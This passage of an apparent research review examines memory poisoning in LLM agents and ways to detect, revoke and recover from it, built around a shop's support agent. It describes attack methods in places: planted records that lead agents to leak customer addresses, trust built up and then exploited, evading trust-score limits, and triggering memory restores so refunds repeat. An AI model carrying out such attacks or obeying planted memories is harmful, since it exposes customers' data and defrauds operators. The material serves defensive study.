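But usefulness alone wouldn't protect a record that kept failing the noise test. With the actual settings for health records, a record with *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.9 would still fall to about 0.01 after ten cycles. The attacker would need a record that both passes the test and earns credit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise test could try to design a record to pass it, though they consider this difficult. They didn't test an attacker who first builds up a record's usefulness.

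Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, provide more direct evidence that usefulness can protect hostile records. Their system, CURATOR, manages memory for agents on small devices such as robots. It ranks a record by its value *V* minus its estimated harm *H*, divided by its size in bytes *b*:

$$\rho=\frac{V-\gamma H}{b}$$

where γ sets how heavily harm counts. *H* includes a provenance term that depends on where the record came from, whether it resembles an instruction, and how often it has reinforced itself across sessions. When the system ranked records by value alone, it kept the poisoned ones and the attack success rate stayed high. Adding provenance brought the rate down to zero.

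Ranking by value alone may have failed partly because CURATOR estimates value without knowing the correct answer. It samples several answers from the agent and checks how well they agree. A convincing false record could make the agent give the same wrong answer every time, and CURATOR would then count the record as helpful.

Attackers can also build up trust and then exploit it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), agents in a network learned during a warm-up phase which of their neighbours to trust. An attacker who answered correctly in that phase later succeeded up to 95% of the time, well above the rate with no trust system. Occasionally updating trust after the warm-up largely restored the defence.

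Another response is to make trust harder to gain than to lose. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), an agent that writes to shared memory starts with a trust score of 1. It loses 0.03 for flagged content and gains 0.015 when someone verifies a memory it wrote, and these amounts shrink slowly as its history grows. If its score falls below 0.3, it can no longer write or delete. An agent that wrote only flagged content would keep its access for about 27 writes, and a patient attacker could avoid losing access by writing two verified memories for each flagged one.

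### Tracing harm back to a memory

After an incident, the shop knows what went wrong, which is evidence that none of these methods use. But it may not suspect the agent's memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, planted documents that looked like company policies in a memory store shared by three agents. In their example, the agents begin putting customer ID numbers in reports to the board. The company retrains the model, but the problem returns because the document is still in memory.

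The researchers applied a standard method for explaining agents' failures to 64 such cases, and it attributed every failure to the model. Their own method, which tests what happens without particular memories, identified the responsible memory in 87.5% of cases and raised no false alarms.

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use a similar idea to clean up after MINJA. Suppose the shop learns from a complaint that its agent gave an address to an impostor who quoted a ticket number, and the log shows which five notes the agent had retrieved. MemAudit removes one note at a time and replays the conversation. If *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, the influence of note *m* is

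$$I(m)=h(\text{original response})-h(\text{response without }m)$$

If removing the note about ticket numbers makes the agent refuse, that note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. If removing the note about the side gate changes nothing, its influence is 1 − 1 = 0.

Replay fails when two notes make the same false claim. The agent still gives out the address when replay removes only one of them, so both have an influence of 0. MemAudit therefore also has a language model check whether each note contradicts others on the same subject. Contradictions between very similar notes count most. The final score weights influence at 60% and contradictions at 40%, after scaling both. MemAudit goes through all the incidents before deleting anything, so that one deletion can't distort the search for the next harmful note.

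The tests used a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, each with three older models, including GPT-4o. Before the audit, attacks succeeded 50–83% of the time. Afterwards, they never succeeded in five of the six combinations. For the sixth, DeepSeek answering questions, the paper reports both 10% and 0% under what appear to be the same conditions. Attacks still succeeded 28–48% of the time with only the replay part of the method, and 32–50% with only the contradictions part. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference.

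These results may be hard to reproduce elsewhere because they depend on the 60/40 weighting. With 40% or 80% of the weight on influence, attacks still succeeded 19–40% of the time. Tan and colleagues compared the weightings and reported the best one on the same tasks, and a shop wouldn't know which weighting suited its own memory. They also measured only the questions and purchases that the attack targeted, so it is unclear how many honest memories the audit deleted.

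MemAudit stopped working once hostile records made up about a quarter of the memory. With 25% hostile records, attacks on the question-answering agent succeeded 40–70% of the time after the audit, hardly better than with no audit. On the shopping agent, the attack success rate rose from zero at 15% hostile records to at least 80% at 24%. At these levels, the hostile records supported one another, so removing one changed little and few of them looked out of place. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole memory in such cases.

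The method also needs a harmful event that somebody noticed and can replay. If the impostor's victim never complains, there is nothing to trace.

Once a shop has found the problem, it might ask the agent to fix its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 scenarios with 24 combinations of model, agent software and memory system. After a successful poisoning, the agent received a neutral request to fix its memory that didn't identify the hostile record. On average, agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86% of cases, but kept all the honest memories they needed in only 63%. They did both in 56%.

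With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases in OpenClaw but 24% in Hermes, so the surrounding software made a large difference. A shop that checked only whether the false claim was gone could easily miss that its customers' delivery notes had also been lost.

### What forgetting throws away

If the email about ticket numbers expires or fades, the agent goes back to what it knew before the email arrived. The woman can send it again. Suppose she does so every time the record expires, four times in 20 sessions, and the agent is as likely to store it each time. The chance of at least one harmful act is then

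$$1-(1-0.39)^4\approx 0.86$$

This is slightly higher than the 0.83 without expiry, because an email that the agent fails to store is followed by another attempt.

DREAM has the same limitation. It lowers a record's weight without noting what was wrong with it, and a new copy of the record would start with no history of suspicion. A-MemGuard saves a lesson from each record it rejects, but those lessons added little protection in its tests.

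MemAudit produces the most useful information because it links a particular claim to the request it affected and the harm that followed. But its last step deletes the record. Unless someone first writes down that people may use ticket numbers to pose as the fraud team, the agent will have no warning when the next email arrives.

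## Is a deleted or revoked memory really gone?

Suppose someone at the shop asks the fraud team, learns that the claim about ticket numbers is false, and deletes the record of the email. If the record is a month old by then, the support agent has probably created other memories based on it.

### What one note leaves behind

On the day the email arrived, the agent might have condensed it with 30 others into a summary that included the line "fraud team confirm identity by ticket number". When a caller quoted a ticket number a week later, the agent retrieved the summary, gave him an address and stored the conversation as a solved case. At the end of the month, it turned several solved cases into a rule: "Accept a ticket number as proof of identity from internal callers." The shop's returns agent then copied the rule into its own memory.

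Deleting the email doesn't delete the summary, the case record or the rule. The agent wrote them in its own words, so a search for the email's wording may miss them. The returns agent's copy may be in a store that the support staff can't edit or don't know about.

A planted instruction can have several copies from the start. In the first session of one run that Yang and colleagues traced, Letta stored an instruction from an email in both an archive and the core memory that it supplies to every session. The copy in core memory was still at the top of the agent's memory before session 20, so deleting only the archived copy would have achieved little.

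Searching for the hostile text doesn't reliably show that it's gone, either. In another of the paper's examples, a memory system called Memora found 12 facts that matched a request, and the poisoned record wasn't among them. But it also fetched seven past episodes linked to those facts, and one contained the hostile text.

Rewriting can also remove a limit that would have made a record harmless. Chen and colleagues' *MemSecBench* gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment instructions that are valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instructions as a supplier preference but omits the date, and in July it sends a payment to the wrong account. Setting an expiry date on the PDF's record wouldn't prevent this, because the preference is a separate record.

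### How much survives when only the original goes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured these leftovers by planting secrets in long chat histories. They added sentences in which the user mentions a private token, followed by a random code. The agent's memory stored the history as raw messages, key facts or one-sentence summaries of each session.

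After deleting a secret code, the researchers tried to get it back by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers who needed a copy of its memory. The residue is the share of codes that the agent still revealed. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

| What the memory held | Residue after deleting only the original | Residue after also treating the summaries |
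| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw messages | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts | 21% | 0% |
| One-sentence summaries | 19% | 0% |

When the agent stored only raw messages, deletion cut the residue from 79% to zero. When it condensed the history into key facts, the residue was 21% whether or not the researchers deleted the original. Condensing had already removed most of the codes, and deleting the original didn't remove the rest. The result for key facts was almost the same with GPT-4o-mini (22%).

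All three ways of treating the summaries removed every code: rewriting them from cleaned text, erasing the code and dropping any summary left empty, and replacing the code with a redaction marker.

These figures probably understate the problem for hostile memories. A summary is less likely to keep a random code than a rule about checking identity, which looks useful. A random code is also easy to find and erase because it always appears in the same form. The claim about ticket numbers could be worded in dozens of ways, and the exact-match test wouldn't detect any of them. The deletion tests were also small, using 50 chat histories.

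Testing for a reworded claim requires a comparison with an agent that never saw the claim, since an agent might come up with the same idea by itself. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark, After-DeleteBench, that makes this comparison. It checks whether the agent can reconstruct deleted information, whether the agent writes that information back into memory, and whether the agent recalls it in a later session.

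### Records marked invalid but still in use

The shop may not want to delete the record. Many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks a record invalid without deleting it. An investigator can then see what the agent believed in March, and a mistaken revocation is easy to reverse. But the mark protects the agent only if something checks it.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether a revoked policy can still influence an agent through five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). Each system received an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as staff sending personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy that prohibited it. An agent then got an ordinary question about the subject, read whatever the memory system returned, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

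There were nine such scenarios, and in five of them the agent's instructions also forbade the unsafe action. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models, for 810 trials per setup. The agent saw the text of the records but not their dates or status, which is how applications normally pass on memories. It therefore saw two contradictory policies with no label showing which was in force.

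The researchers supplied the policies in two ways. In direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the system allowed this. In indirect insertion, they described the policy change in ordinary text, and the system had to determine what to revoke.

None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case, and they failed in different ways:

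- Revocation not recorded: with indirect insertion, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both policies and never marked the old one.
- Revocation hidden: Zep marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios but didn't pass the mark on, so an application couldn't filter by it.
- Revocation ignored: Graphiti recorded the mark and made it available, but its default search returned the revoked policy anyway. So did mem0 when the researchers turned off its filter for expired records.

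The paper's abstract goes further and reports that no system enforces revocation by default. This is too strong, because mem0 withheld marked records until the researchers changed a setting. With direct insertion, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy.

In every scenario, Graphiti and the altered version of mem0 returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tend to have more absolute wording, which similarity search favours. But the researchers wrote the policies themselves, so real ones might not follow this pattern as consistently.

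Agents took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with mem0, or 43.1% overall. An agent that picked one of two contradictory policies at random would do about as badly, so the average alone doesn't show that agents preferred the revoked one. But in the three policy scenarios where the agent's instructions contained no rule against the action, agents followed the revoked policy 87% of the time. Where the instructions did contain such a rule, the rate was 13%, and most of those cases came from one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups covered different actions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

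Stronger models weren't reliably safer. The rate was 15% for Grok-4-Fast, 33% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

One scenario is especially relevant to stored attacks because its revoked record was an instruction to grant access, rather than a policy. Agents obeyed the instruction in 64% of trials. If the shop kept the woman's messages in its agent's memory and marked them "do not use", the agent might read them without seeing the mark.

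Shen and colleagues compared several defences on the two setups that returned revoked records:

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the agent's chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Returning only records that aren't marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the agent couldn't tell which facts had been replaced. The check on actions had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the text of the revoked policies. The filter worked because the revoked text never reached the agent.

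The shop could write "do not use" in the record's text, where the agent would see it. This might work better than the general instruction, but the researchers didn't test it. Unlike quarantine, it would still let the hostile text into the agent's context and risk losing the warning the next time the agent summarised its notes.

### A guard at the moment of reading

A filter relies on a mark to identify deleted or revoked memories, but some systems don't make that mark or don't share it. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and checks the records each search returns.

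The guard first withholds anything the memory system has marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other and withholds the older one. To decide whether records *x* and *y* concern the same subject, it compares their sets of content words, *W*:

$$\text{overlap}(x,y)=\frac{|W(x)\cap W(y)|}{\min(|W(x)|,|W(y)|)}$$

The overlap must be at least 0.45. The records must also show a sign of disagreement, such as opposite words, different numbers or a "not" in only one of them.

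Suppose the shop's memory contains "Fraud team staff prove identity by ticket number" and "Ticket numbers do not prove identity". The first has seven content words. The second has four, all of which occur in the first, so the overlap is 4/4 = 1. Because the overlap is this high and only one sentence contains "not", the guard treats them as contradictory and withholds the older one.

If the guard can't tell which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An early version used search rank in place of age. On a memory system that supplied no dates, this version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

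With marks available, the final guard matched the filter's 0% rate of unsafe actions. Without marks, it prevented all unsafe actions on mem0, where few occurred even with no defence. On Zep, it reduced the rate only from 45% to 39%, because Zep had split policies into fragments and revoked only some of them. On Graphiti and cognee, it did slightly worse than no defence. It also sometimes withheld current facts, including 8 of 25 in one setup.

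The guard is meant for ordinary policy changes, and an attacker could exploit its preference for the newer record. If the woman repeated her claim after the shop had corrected it, hers would be the newer record, and the guard might withhold the shop's correction and let her claim through. Shen and colleagues didn't test this, but a shop that used the guard would at least need to stop a customer's email from overruling the shop's policy.

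### When the agent records its own decision

Filtering out the revoked record is also not enough once an agent has acted on it and saved what it did. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti. When an agent took the unsafe action, the researchers saved its decision as a new record, then gave three related tasks to new agents with the filter switched on. Those agents took the unsafe action in 72%, 79% and 83% of cases, because the filter removed the revoked policy but not the record of the decision, which had never been revoked.

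The effect was much smaller when the decision went through Graphiti's normal process for extracting memories. Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, and the later agents acted unsafely in 8–13% of cases. The risk is therefore greatest when developers deliberately log their agents' decisions in searchable memory, as happens whenever the support agent stores a solved case.

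A second agent isn't necessarily a safeguard if it reads the same memory. In another experiment, one agent carried out a task and a reviewer separately judged which action the policy required. When the first agent had acted unsafely, the reviewer chose the same action 96% of the time, and still did so 82% of the time when the first agent hadn't saved its decision. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because most combinations of model and scenario gave the same result in all ten trials. With the filter on for every agent, neither chose the unsafe action.

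The researchers also gave agents decoy tools, such as a command line. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs with no defence and in 2.2% with the filter. A safeguard that blocked dangerous commands left the rate at 17.2%, because the revoked policy permitted actions that the safeguard's rules didn't classify as dangerous.

### Deleting, restoring and replaying

To repair its memory properly, the shop has to remove everything that came from the email and keep everything else. Recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack because, as Chen and colleagues point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, one successful attempt proves that an attack works, but proof of recovery has to cover every place where the influence might return. They found little research on repairing whatever was derived from a bad record.

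Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, compares ways to do this. The system gives every stored item a list of its parents, meaning the messages, documents and memories that went into it. Once someone identifies a hostile item, recovery takes three steps:

1. The system follows the links from the hostile item to every memory derived from it, directly or through other memories, and revokes them all.
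2. It repeats only the writing steps that used tainted material, this time without that material.
3. If it can't repeat those steps safely, it restores an earlier state of the whole memory and reruns everything that came after.

For the shop, the system would revoke the summary that mentioned ticket numbers and write a new one from the other 30 emails that day. The new summary would still include a customer's note from the old one about leaving parcels at the side gate.

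Uyar tested this in a simulation with eight chains of tasks. Each chain had four sessions: an attack, ordinary work, a test of whether the attack still worked, and a test of whether the agent remembered useful facts. The table gives the results for undisguised attacks on a searchable memory.

| Method | Attack still works | Correct answers from useful memories | Model calls after detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
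| Do nothing | Always | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the hostile source | Never | 0% | 8 |
| Erase all memory | Never | 0% | 8 |
| Revoke tainted memories without replay | Never | 0% | 8 |
| Restore an earlier state and rerun the rest | Never | 75% | 17 |
| Revoke and replay selectively | Never | 75% | 9 |

Even doing nothing took eight calls, so the recovery itself apparently took one call with selective replay and nine with a full restore. Replay was essential to keep useful facts. In one chain, the agent read a hostile reference file and saved both a harmful instruction and a genuine fact about expenses. Revoking what came from that session without rebuilding it would have lost the fact.

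Deleting the hostile source stopped the attack here because Uyar's version of deletion discarded all the state that the agent had carried forward. The shop would delete only the email, which wouldn't stop the attack.

The method worked less well with rolling summaries, where each summary builds on the one before. The system classified selective replay as unsafe in every such case and restored the earlier state instead, which took the full 17 calls. One hostile sentence can affect all later summaries, so there may be little clean material left to save.

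Uyar also tried selective replay with a real language model, Qwen2.5-14B, on two of the task chains. The attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six with it, and the agent kept the useful facts. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and Uyar picked the chains where the method had looked strongest.

The method's guarantee depends on three strong assumptions: the record of parents is complete, the investigator has identified every hostile source, and repeating a step with the same clean inputs gives the same result. Language models don't always give the same result from the same inputs. If the two agents kept separate logs, the record of parents would also be incomplete for the returns agent's copy.

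Restoring an earlier state doesn't require a list of parents, but someone has to know when the attack began. If the woman had sent an earlier email that nobody noticed, the restored memory would contain it. An old copy may also bring back records that the shop has since deleted for good reasons, including data that a customer asked it to erase.

### Scoring a recovery

A clean-up can fail by leaving hostile records, by destroying useful ones or by letting the hostile ones return. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, reports a score that covers all three, called Recovery-Completeness. It comes from *PurgeBench*, a benchmark that Munirathinam published separately in 2026 on the research repository Zenodo:

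$$RC=\frac{2\cdot ER\cdot UR}{ER+UR}\times RR$$

*ER* is the eradication of hostile records, *UR* is how much useful memory remains, and *RR* is resistance to re-emergence. The fraction is the harmonic mean of *ER* and *UR*, which is low if either is low. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score 0, because *ER* is 0 in the first case and *UR* is 0 in the second.

Suppose the shop's memory has 20 hostile records and 100 useful ones. A clean-up removes 15 of the hostile records and keeps 90 of the useful ones, so *ER* is 0.75 and *UR* is 0.90. Their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65, or about 0.82. Over the next month, the agent recreates three of the 15 removed records from old summaries, which a check on the day of the clean-up would have missed. If we measure *RR* as the share of removed records that stayed deleted, it is 12/15 = 0.80, and the final score is 0.82 × 0.80, or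 about 0.65.

Munirathinam planted 30 hostile records and tested seven recovery methods. The best method, which deleted everything from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. It eliminated openly hostile records, laundered records, dormant records and harmful procedures, but had no effect on a fifth class called entangled records.

An entangled record contains hostile text inside a true and useful memory from a trusted source. Suppose a shop receives this note from a courier's system it trusts: "Leave parcels at the side gate; the fraud team may change the address by quoting a ticket number." The note would pass a source check. Deleting it would remove the false rule about the fraud team, but would also lose the correct instruction to use the side gate. Every automatic procedure either failed on these records or destroyed useful memory too.

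Munirathinam's recovery tool therefore sets aside suspicious records from trusted sources for a person to review. A future tool might remove only the hostile words. That looks feasible for the courier's note, where a semicolon separates the two claims, but would be harder if the agent had blended them together. The tool would also have to identify which claim was false.

The detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 as a recovery method. The planted records were plausible false facts, which give a content filter little to detect. A method that removed one of the 30 records and lost nothing useful would score about 0.065 before any deduction for re-emergence, so the detectors probably found almost nothing.

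Munirathinam created the benchmark, the memory format and the recovery tool, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. The top-scoring procedure also relied on the format's provenance field, so an organization whose records have missing or wrong sources should expect a lower score.

### Restored memory can repeat a payment

Restoring memory doesn't undo anything the agent has done in the outside world. If the shop returns its agent to the state it was in before the email, the agent forgets the refunds it has paid since then and may pay them again.

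Banks often detect duplicates by checking each payment's reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) explains why this can fail with agents. An ordinary program that retries a payment can send the same number again, but a language model may generate a new one after the agent is restored to an earlier state, and the bank then accepts the retry as a separate transaction. The paper collects reports of problems with repeated or irreversible actions in 12 agent frameworks. The documentation for one of them, Google's ADK, warns that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on outside services.

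An attacker might exploit this by getting a refund and then giving the shop a reason to restore the agent's memory. Selective replay reduces the danger because it repeats only the steps that write memories. Uyar's experiments didn't cover payments, though, because the test agent could only search and read documents.

The shop could use ordinary code to derive the reference number from the order, so a second refund for the same order would carry the same number. It could also keep the log of completed actions outside the memory it restores and have the payment software check that log before paying. The agent shouldn't retrieve the log as a source of examples, because the log would still show that someone quoted a ticket number and received an address.

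## Which parts of an episode are worth keeping, for how long, and who should hold them?

After the shop repairs its agent's memory, it still has the four messages about the sister's parcel, the email about ticket numbers, and whatever its staff learned from them. Keeping these records can prevent harm or cause it, and the balance depends on the record and who holds it.

### A cost comparison

Over a period such as a year, the value of keeping a record is roughly

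$$V=n\,b\,L-r\,p\,H-m\,f\,c-k$$

- Attackers use the tactic *n* times. The record lowers each attempt's chance of success by *b*, and a successful attack costs *L*.
- The acting agent reads the record *r* times. Each reading has a chance *p* of causing a harmful act, which costs *H*.
- Honest customers make *m* requests that resemble the attack. The record raises the share refused by *f*, and each wrongful refusal costs *c*.
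- Storing, protecting and reviewing the record costs *k*.

Deleting the record has a value of zero, so the shop should keep it if *V* is positive. Who holds the record mainly affects the second term, which is close to zero if the acting agent never reads the record.

The shop would have to guess most of these numbers. Two of them, *b* and *f*, are also easy to misread, because they measure the change the record makes, not the overall rates of attack and refusal.

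### Example one: records of how past attacks ended

Han's experiment, in which agents remembered either refusing or complying with an earlier attack, gives enough data for a rough calculation. Assume that the agent retrieves exactly one outcome record whenever an attack arrives, that the record closely matches the attack, and that Han's average rates apply. If a share *q* of the retrieved records truly describe failed attacks and the rest describe successful ones, the percentage of attacks that the agent fails to refuse is

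$$6.2q+81.2(1-q)=81.2-75.0q$$

Without memory, the rate was 40.0%. With memory, the rate is the same when *q*, the share of retrieved records that describe refusals, is 41.2/75.0, or about 0.55. The records lower the rate only when *q* is above that. The rate is 13.7% at *q* = 0.9 and about 62% at *q* = 0.25.

The break-even point varies a lot between the four setups that Han tested:

| Setup | Failed to refuse without memory | Break-even *q* |
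| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, strong label, forged line | 85% | 0.16 |
| OpenClaw, weak label | 55% | 0.53 |
| OpenClaw, strong label | 10% | 0.80 |
| Claude Code, strong label | 10% | 0.88 |

Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so these estimates are rough. But the pattern makes sense, because an agent that already refuses nine attacks in ten gains little from remembering another refusal and could lose a lot from remembering a successful attack. Keeping successful attacks out of memory therefore matters more as the agent's other defences improve.

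The shop can't easily determine its own *q*, because a successful attack that nobody noticed is stored as a solved case. The shop could instead control *q* by letting the agent retrieve only refusals that a person has confirmed.

The calculation still requires a value for *f*, which Han didn't measure for memories. It also fails if the agent retrieves several records at once, since opposite records can cancel each other out.

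### Example two: a guard that remembers tactics

Suppose the shop gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Assume that 1% of the harmless requests, or 999, resemble attacks, and that the guard never refuses the other harmless requests. If the guard refuses 28% of the 999, it turns away about 280 honest customers, and if it refuses 7%, it turns away about 70.

The 1% is invented, and the totals scale with it. If 5% of harmless requests resembled attacks, the guards would turn away about 1,400 and 350 customers. The refusal rates are the low ends of the ranges that Choi and colleagues measured for other memory-based guards and for MEMBRANE. At the high ends, 53% and 14%, the guards would turn away about 530 and 140 customers if 1% of harmless requests resembled attacks.

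These totals include people the guard would have refused without any memory. To isolate the effect of the memory, we can apply the average rates from Choi and colleagues' tests on agent tasks to the same 100 attacks and 999 similar requests:

| What the guard remembers | Attacks stopped | Honest customers refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 64 | 143 |
| Descriptions of attacks only | 81 | 273 |
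| Attacks paired with harmless requests, plus the retrieval critic | 78 | 140 |

Compared with no memory, the paired records stop about 14 more attacks and refuse slightly fewer customers, so they are worth keeping however the shop weighs leaks against wrongful refusals, with few exceptions. Attack-only records stop about 17 more attacks than no memory but refuse 130 more customers, or roughly seven for each extra attack stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a leaked address harms the shop more than seven wrongful refusals do. But replacing the paired records with attack-only ones would stop only three more attacks and refuse another 133 customers, or about 44 for each extra attack stopped.

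The shop could also make *c* much lower by using an identity check instead of a refusal, and a fairly indiscriminate guard could then be worthwhile. It would still have to test its own guard, since MEMBRANE's refusal rate varied widely between models.

### Who should hold each record

For the support agent, the comparison favours something like this:

| Record | Acting agent | Guard | Operator | How long |
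| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text | No | Only as activations, if at all | Yes, with restricted access | Until the investigation and any legal case end, or while it is useful for testing |
| Outcome | Confirmed refusals only, if tests show a benefit | Reviewed examples | Yes | Until the shop's policy or software changes |
| Tactic record | As a fixed procedure | Yes, with examples of what to allow | Master copy | While it prevents more harm than it causes |
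| Judgement about the person | No | A narrow flag | The evidence for the flag | Days or weeks, unless attempts continue |
| Audit log | No | No | Yes | Longer than attacks usually take to surface |

The hostile text is the part most clearly not worth keeping in the acting agent's memory. The agent gains little from it, since raw past requests helped even Choi and colleagues' guard much less than descriptions of tactics did, and the danger is larger than the gain. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system called MilaMem with 360 attacks from MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark. With no checks, 60% of the agent's answers followed the poisoned memory. Using a language model to screen records at both storage and retrieval cut this to about 11%. For messages it already knows are hostile, the shop can do better than screening by leaving them out of the agent's memory altogether.

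A system can keep hostile content in an agent's store and still stop the agent from using it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a system that records a document's claims as things the document said, then uses the channel and the user's own words to decide how the agent may use each claim. The system wrote the injected memory in 38% of attacks with GPT-5.6-terra and 58% with GPT-4o-mini. But that memory reached the context for the attacker's target query in 1.1% and 2.8% of cases, compared with 30% and 56% without a defence. Attacks succeeded 2.6% and 6.2% of the time.

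The researchers also rewrote the attacks to get around the design, for example by signing a document as the account owner. None of these changes gave a document more authority. This is good evidence that storing material can be separated from using it, at least when the system labels the channel correctly. For a shop with simpler software, a separate memory store is easier to check.

Where a memory sits in the agent's context also affects *p*. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, an attack that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. If a developer copied a project and approved a routine installation, hostile text could enter the agent's persistent memory and, from there, its system prompt, where the model gives text a lot of weight. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. An attacker could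 presumably still write to the memory, but the text would carry less weight.

The record of attack tactics belongs mainly with the guard. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* avoids copying the attack into the record by instructing the model that writes the rules to describe the method of attack and leave out the user's request, commands and any harmful details. After the system had learned rules from four families of attack, it refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The paper attributes these errors to a classifier that misread phrases such as "kill a process", not to the growing memory. XSTest consists of deliberately misleading chat prompts, so the rate for a shop could be quite different.

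The acting agent can benefit from the discovery of a tactic without remembering the episode. The shop could write a permanent instruction not to release an address until the login system confirms that the requester is the account holder, and enforce it in the software that looks up orders. The rule would work against the fraud officer story, the courier story and stories nobody has thought of yet. The agent would also have less need to remember attacks, because the software would withhold the address even if a lie fooled the agent.

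The operator can keep the evidence behind a judgement about the woman, while the guard sees only the flag that triggers an identity check.

Only investigators need the audit log, and its retention period should depend on how long attacks take to show up. If a system keeps old versions of a memory for 30 days and a planted record first causes harm in week six, the version that showed where the record came from may be gone.

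### What the published guidance recommends

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for agents' memories of events: users should be able to understand them, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit them. DeChant worries mainly about what a capable agent might do with its own memories, such as deceive people or work out its situation, and less about outsiders who plant text, but the principles suit both problems. DeChant also argues that memories may be easier to keep from an agent than other kinds of information.

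The research organisation RAND favours deletion. Its *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* advises developers to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it, so that the AI system can't retrieve it. The aims include preventing the reuse of dangerous queries and the exposure of private data.

OWASP (2025) lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for agentic applications. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida applies that entry's nine guidelines to a personal health-tracking project. One is to "expire unverified memory to limit poison persistence". Others are to use snapshots, rollback and quarantine, and to require two separate signs of trust, such as a provenance score and a human-verified tag, before a high-impact memory reaches the agent. OWASP also warns against automatically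 feeding an agent's own outputs back into trusted memory. In a separate guide to agentic threats, OWASP advises developers to limit how long agents keep sensitive memories, but also to keep snapshots and a history of how the agent's knowledge changed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts more weight on preservation. Its guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers security incidents in general, not AI agents specifically. It treats incident data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution. Organisations should protect the data's integrity and provenance and let only authorised people see it. How long they keep it should depend on their own policies, the chance of prosecution, and the cost of storing the data and the equipment needed to read it. Nelson and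 colleagues also encourage organisations to share attackers' tactics, because the same attacks often hit several of them at once.

Taken literally, these positions conflict. If the shop purged the four messages, as RAND's title suggests, it would destroy what NIST regards as evidence. OWASP recommends both snapshots and expiry, but a snapshot can preserve the planted record that expiry is meant to remove.

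Keeping separate stores resolves most of this. RAND is concerned that an AI system might retrieve old material, but accepts encryption as an alternative to deletion. The shop can follow both RAND and NIST by deleting the messages from the agent's memory and keeping an encrypted copy that only investigators can open. It can also safely keep snapshots out of the agent's reach, as long as someone checks each one before restoring it.

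DeChant's rule against editing conflicts with common practice, because many agents write and revise their own notes. One compromise lets the agent edit its working notes while a separate log keeps every version. This preserves the original evidence, though a badly written note can still mislead the agent.

Some conflicts remain no matter where the shop keeps the records. DeChant wants users to be able to delete memories, but the support agent's user is the customer, and a customer who attacked the agent could delete the evidence. Letting only the shop delete memories prevents this, but an honest customer then has to rely on the shop and her legal rights to get her data deleted. An encrypted log that names her still contains personal data. DeChant also wants people to be able to understand the memories, but if a guard stores attacks as activations, people can't understand them unless the operator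 keeps readable copies.

### How long should a tactic record last?

Nobody appears to have published a tested retention period for tactic records. Nelson and colleagues set no fixed period for evidence. Velida suggests deleting conversations after 90 days, or 30 if they are sensitive, and gives sample code in which a message's trust falls by about 1% a day. A fully trusted message would drop below the code's threshold of 0.5 after 69 days, unless a person had verified it. These are one developer's choices for conversations in a side project. Exempting verified messages is still a useful idea, because OWASP wants unverified memory to expire, and a tactic that staff have reviewed is no longer unverified.

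Comparing costs is a better way to decide. If only the guard reads the record, the shop should keep it as long as the losses it prevents, *nbL*, exceed the cost of wrongful refusals and storage, *mfc* + *k*. In an invented example, a leaked address costs the shop €2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs €5. The record lowers an attack's chance of success by 15 percentage points, causes ten extra wrongful refusals a month, and costs almost nothing to store. The record therefore costs about €50 a month and saves an average of €300 per attempt, so it pays for itself if there is at least one attempt every six months.

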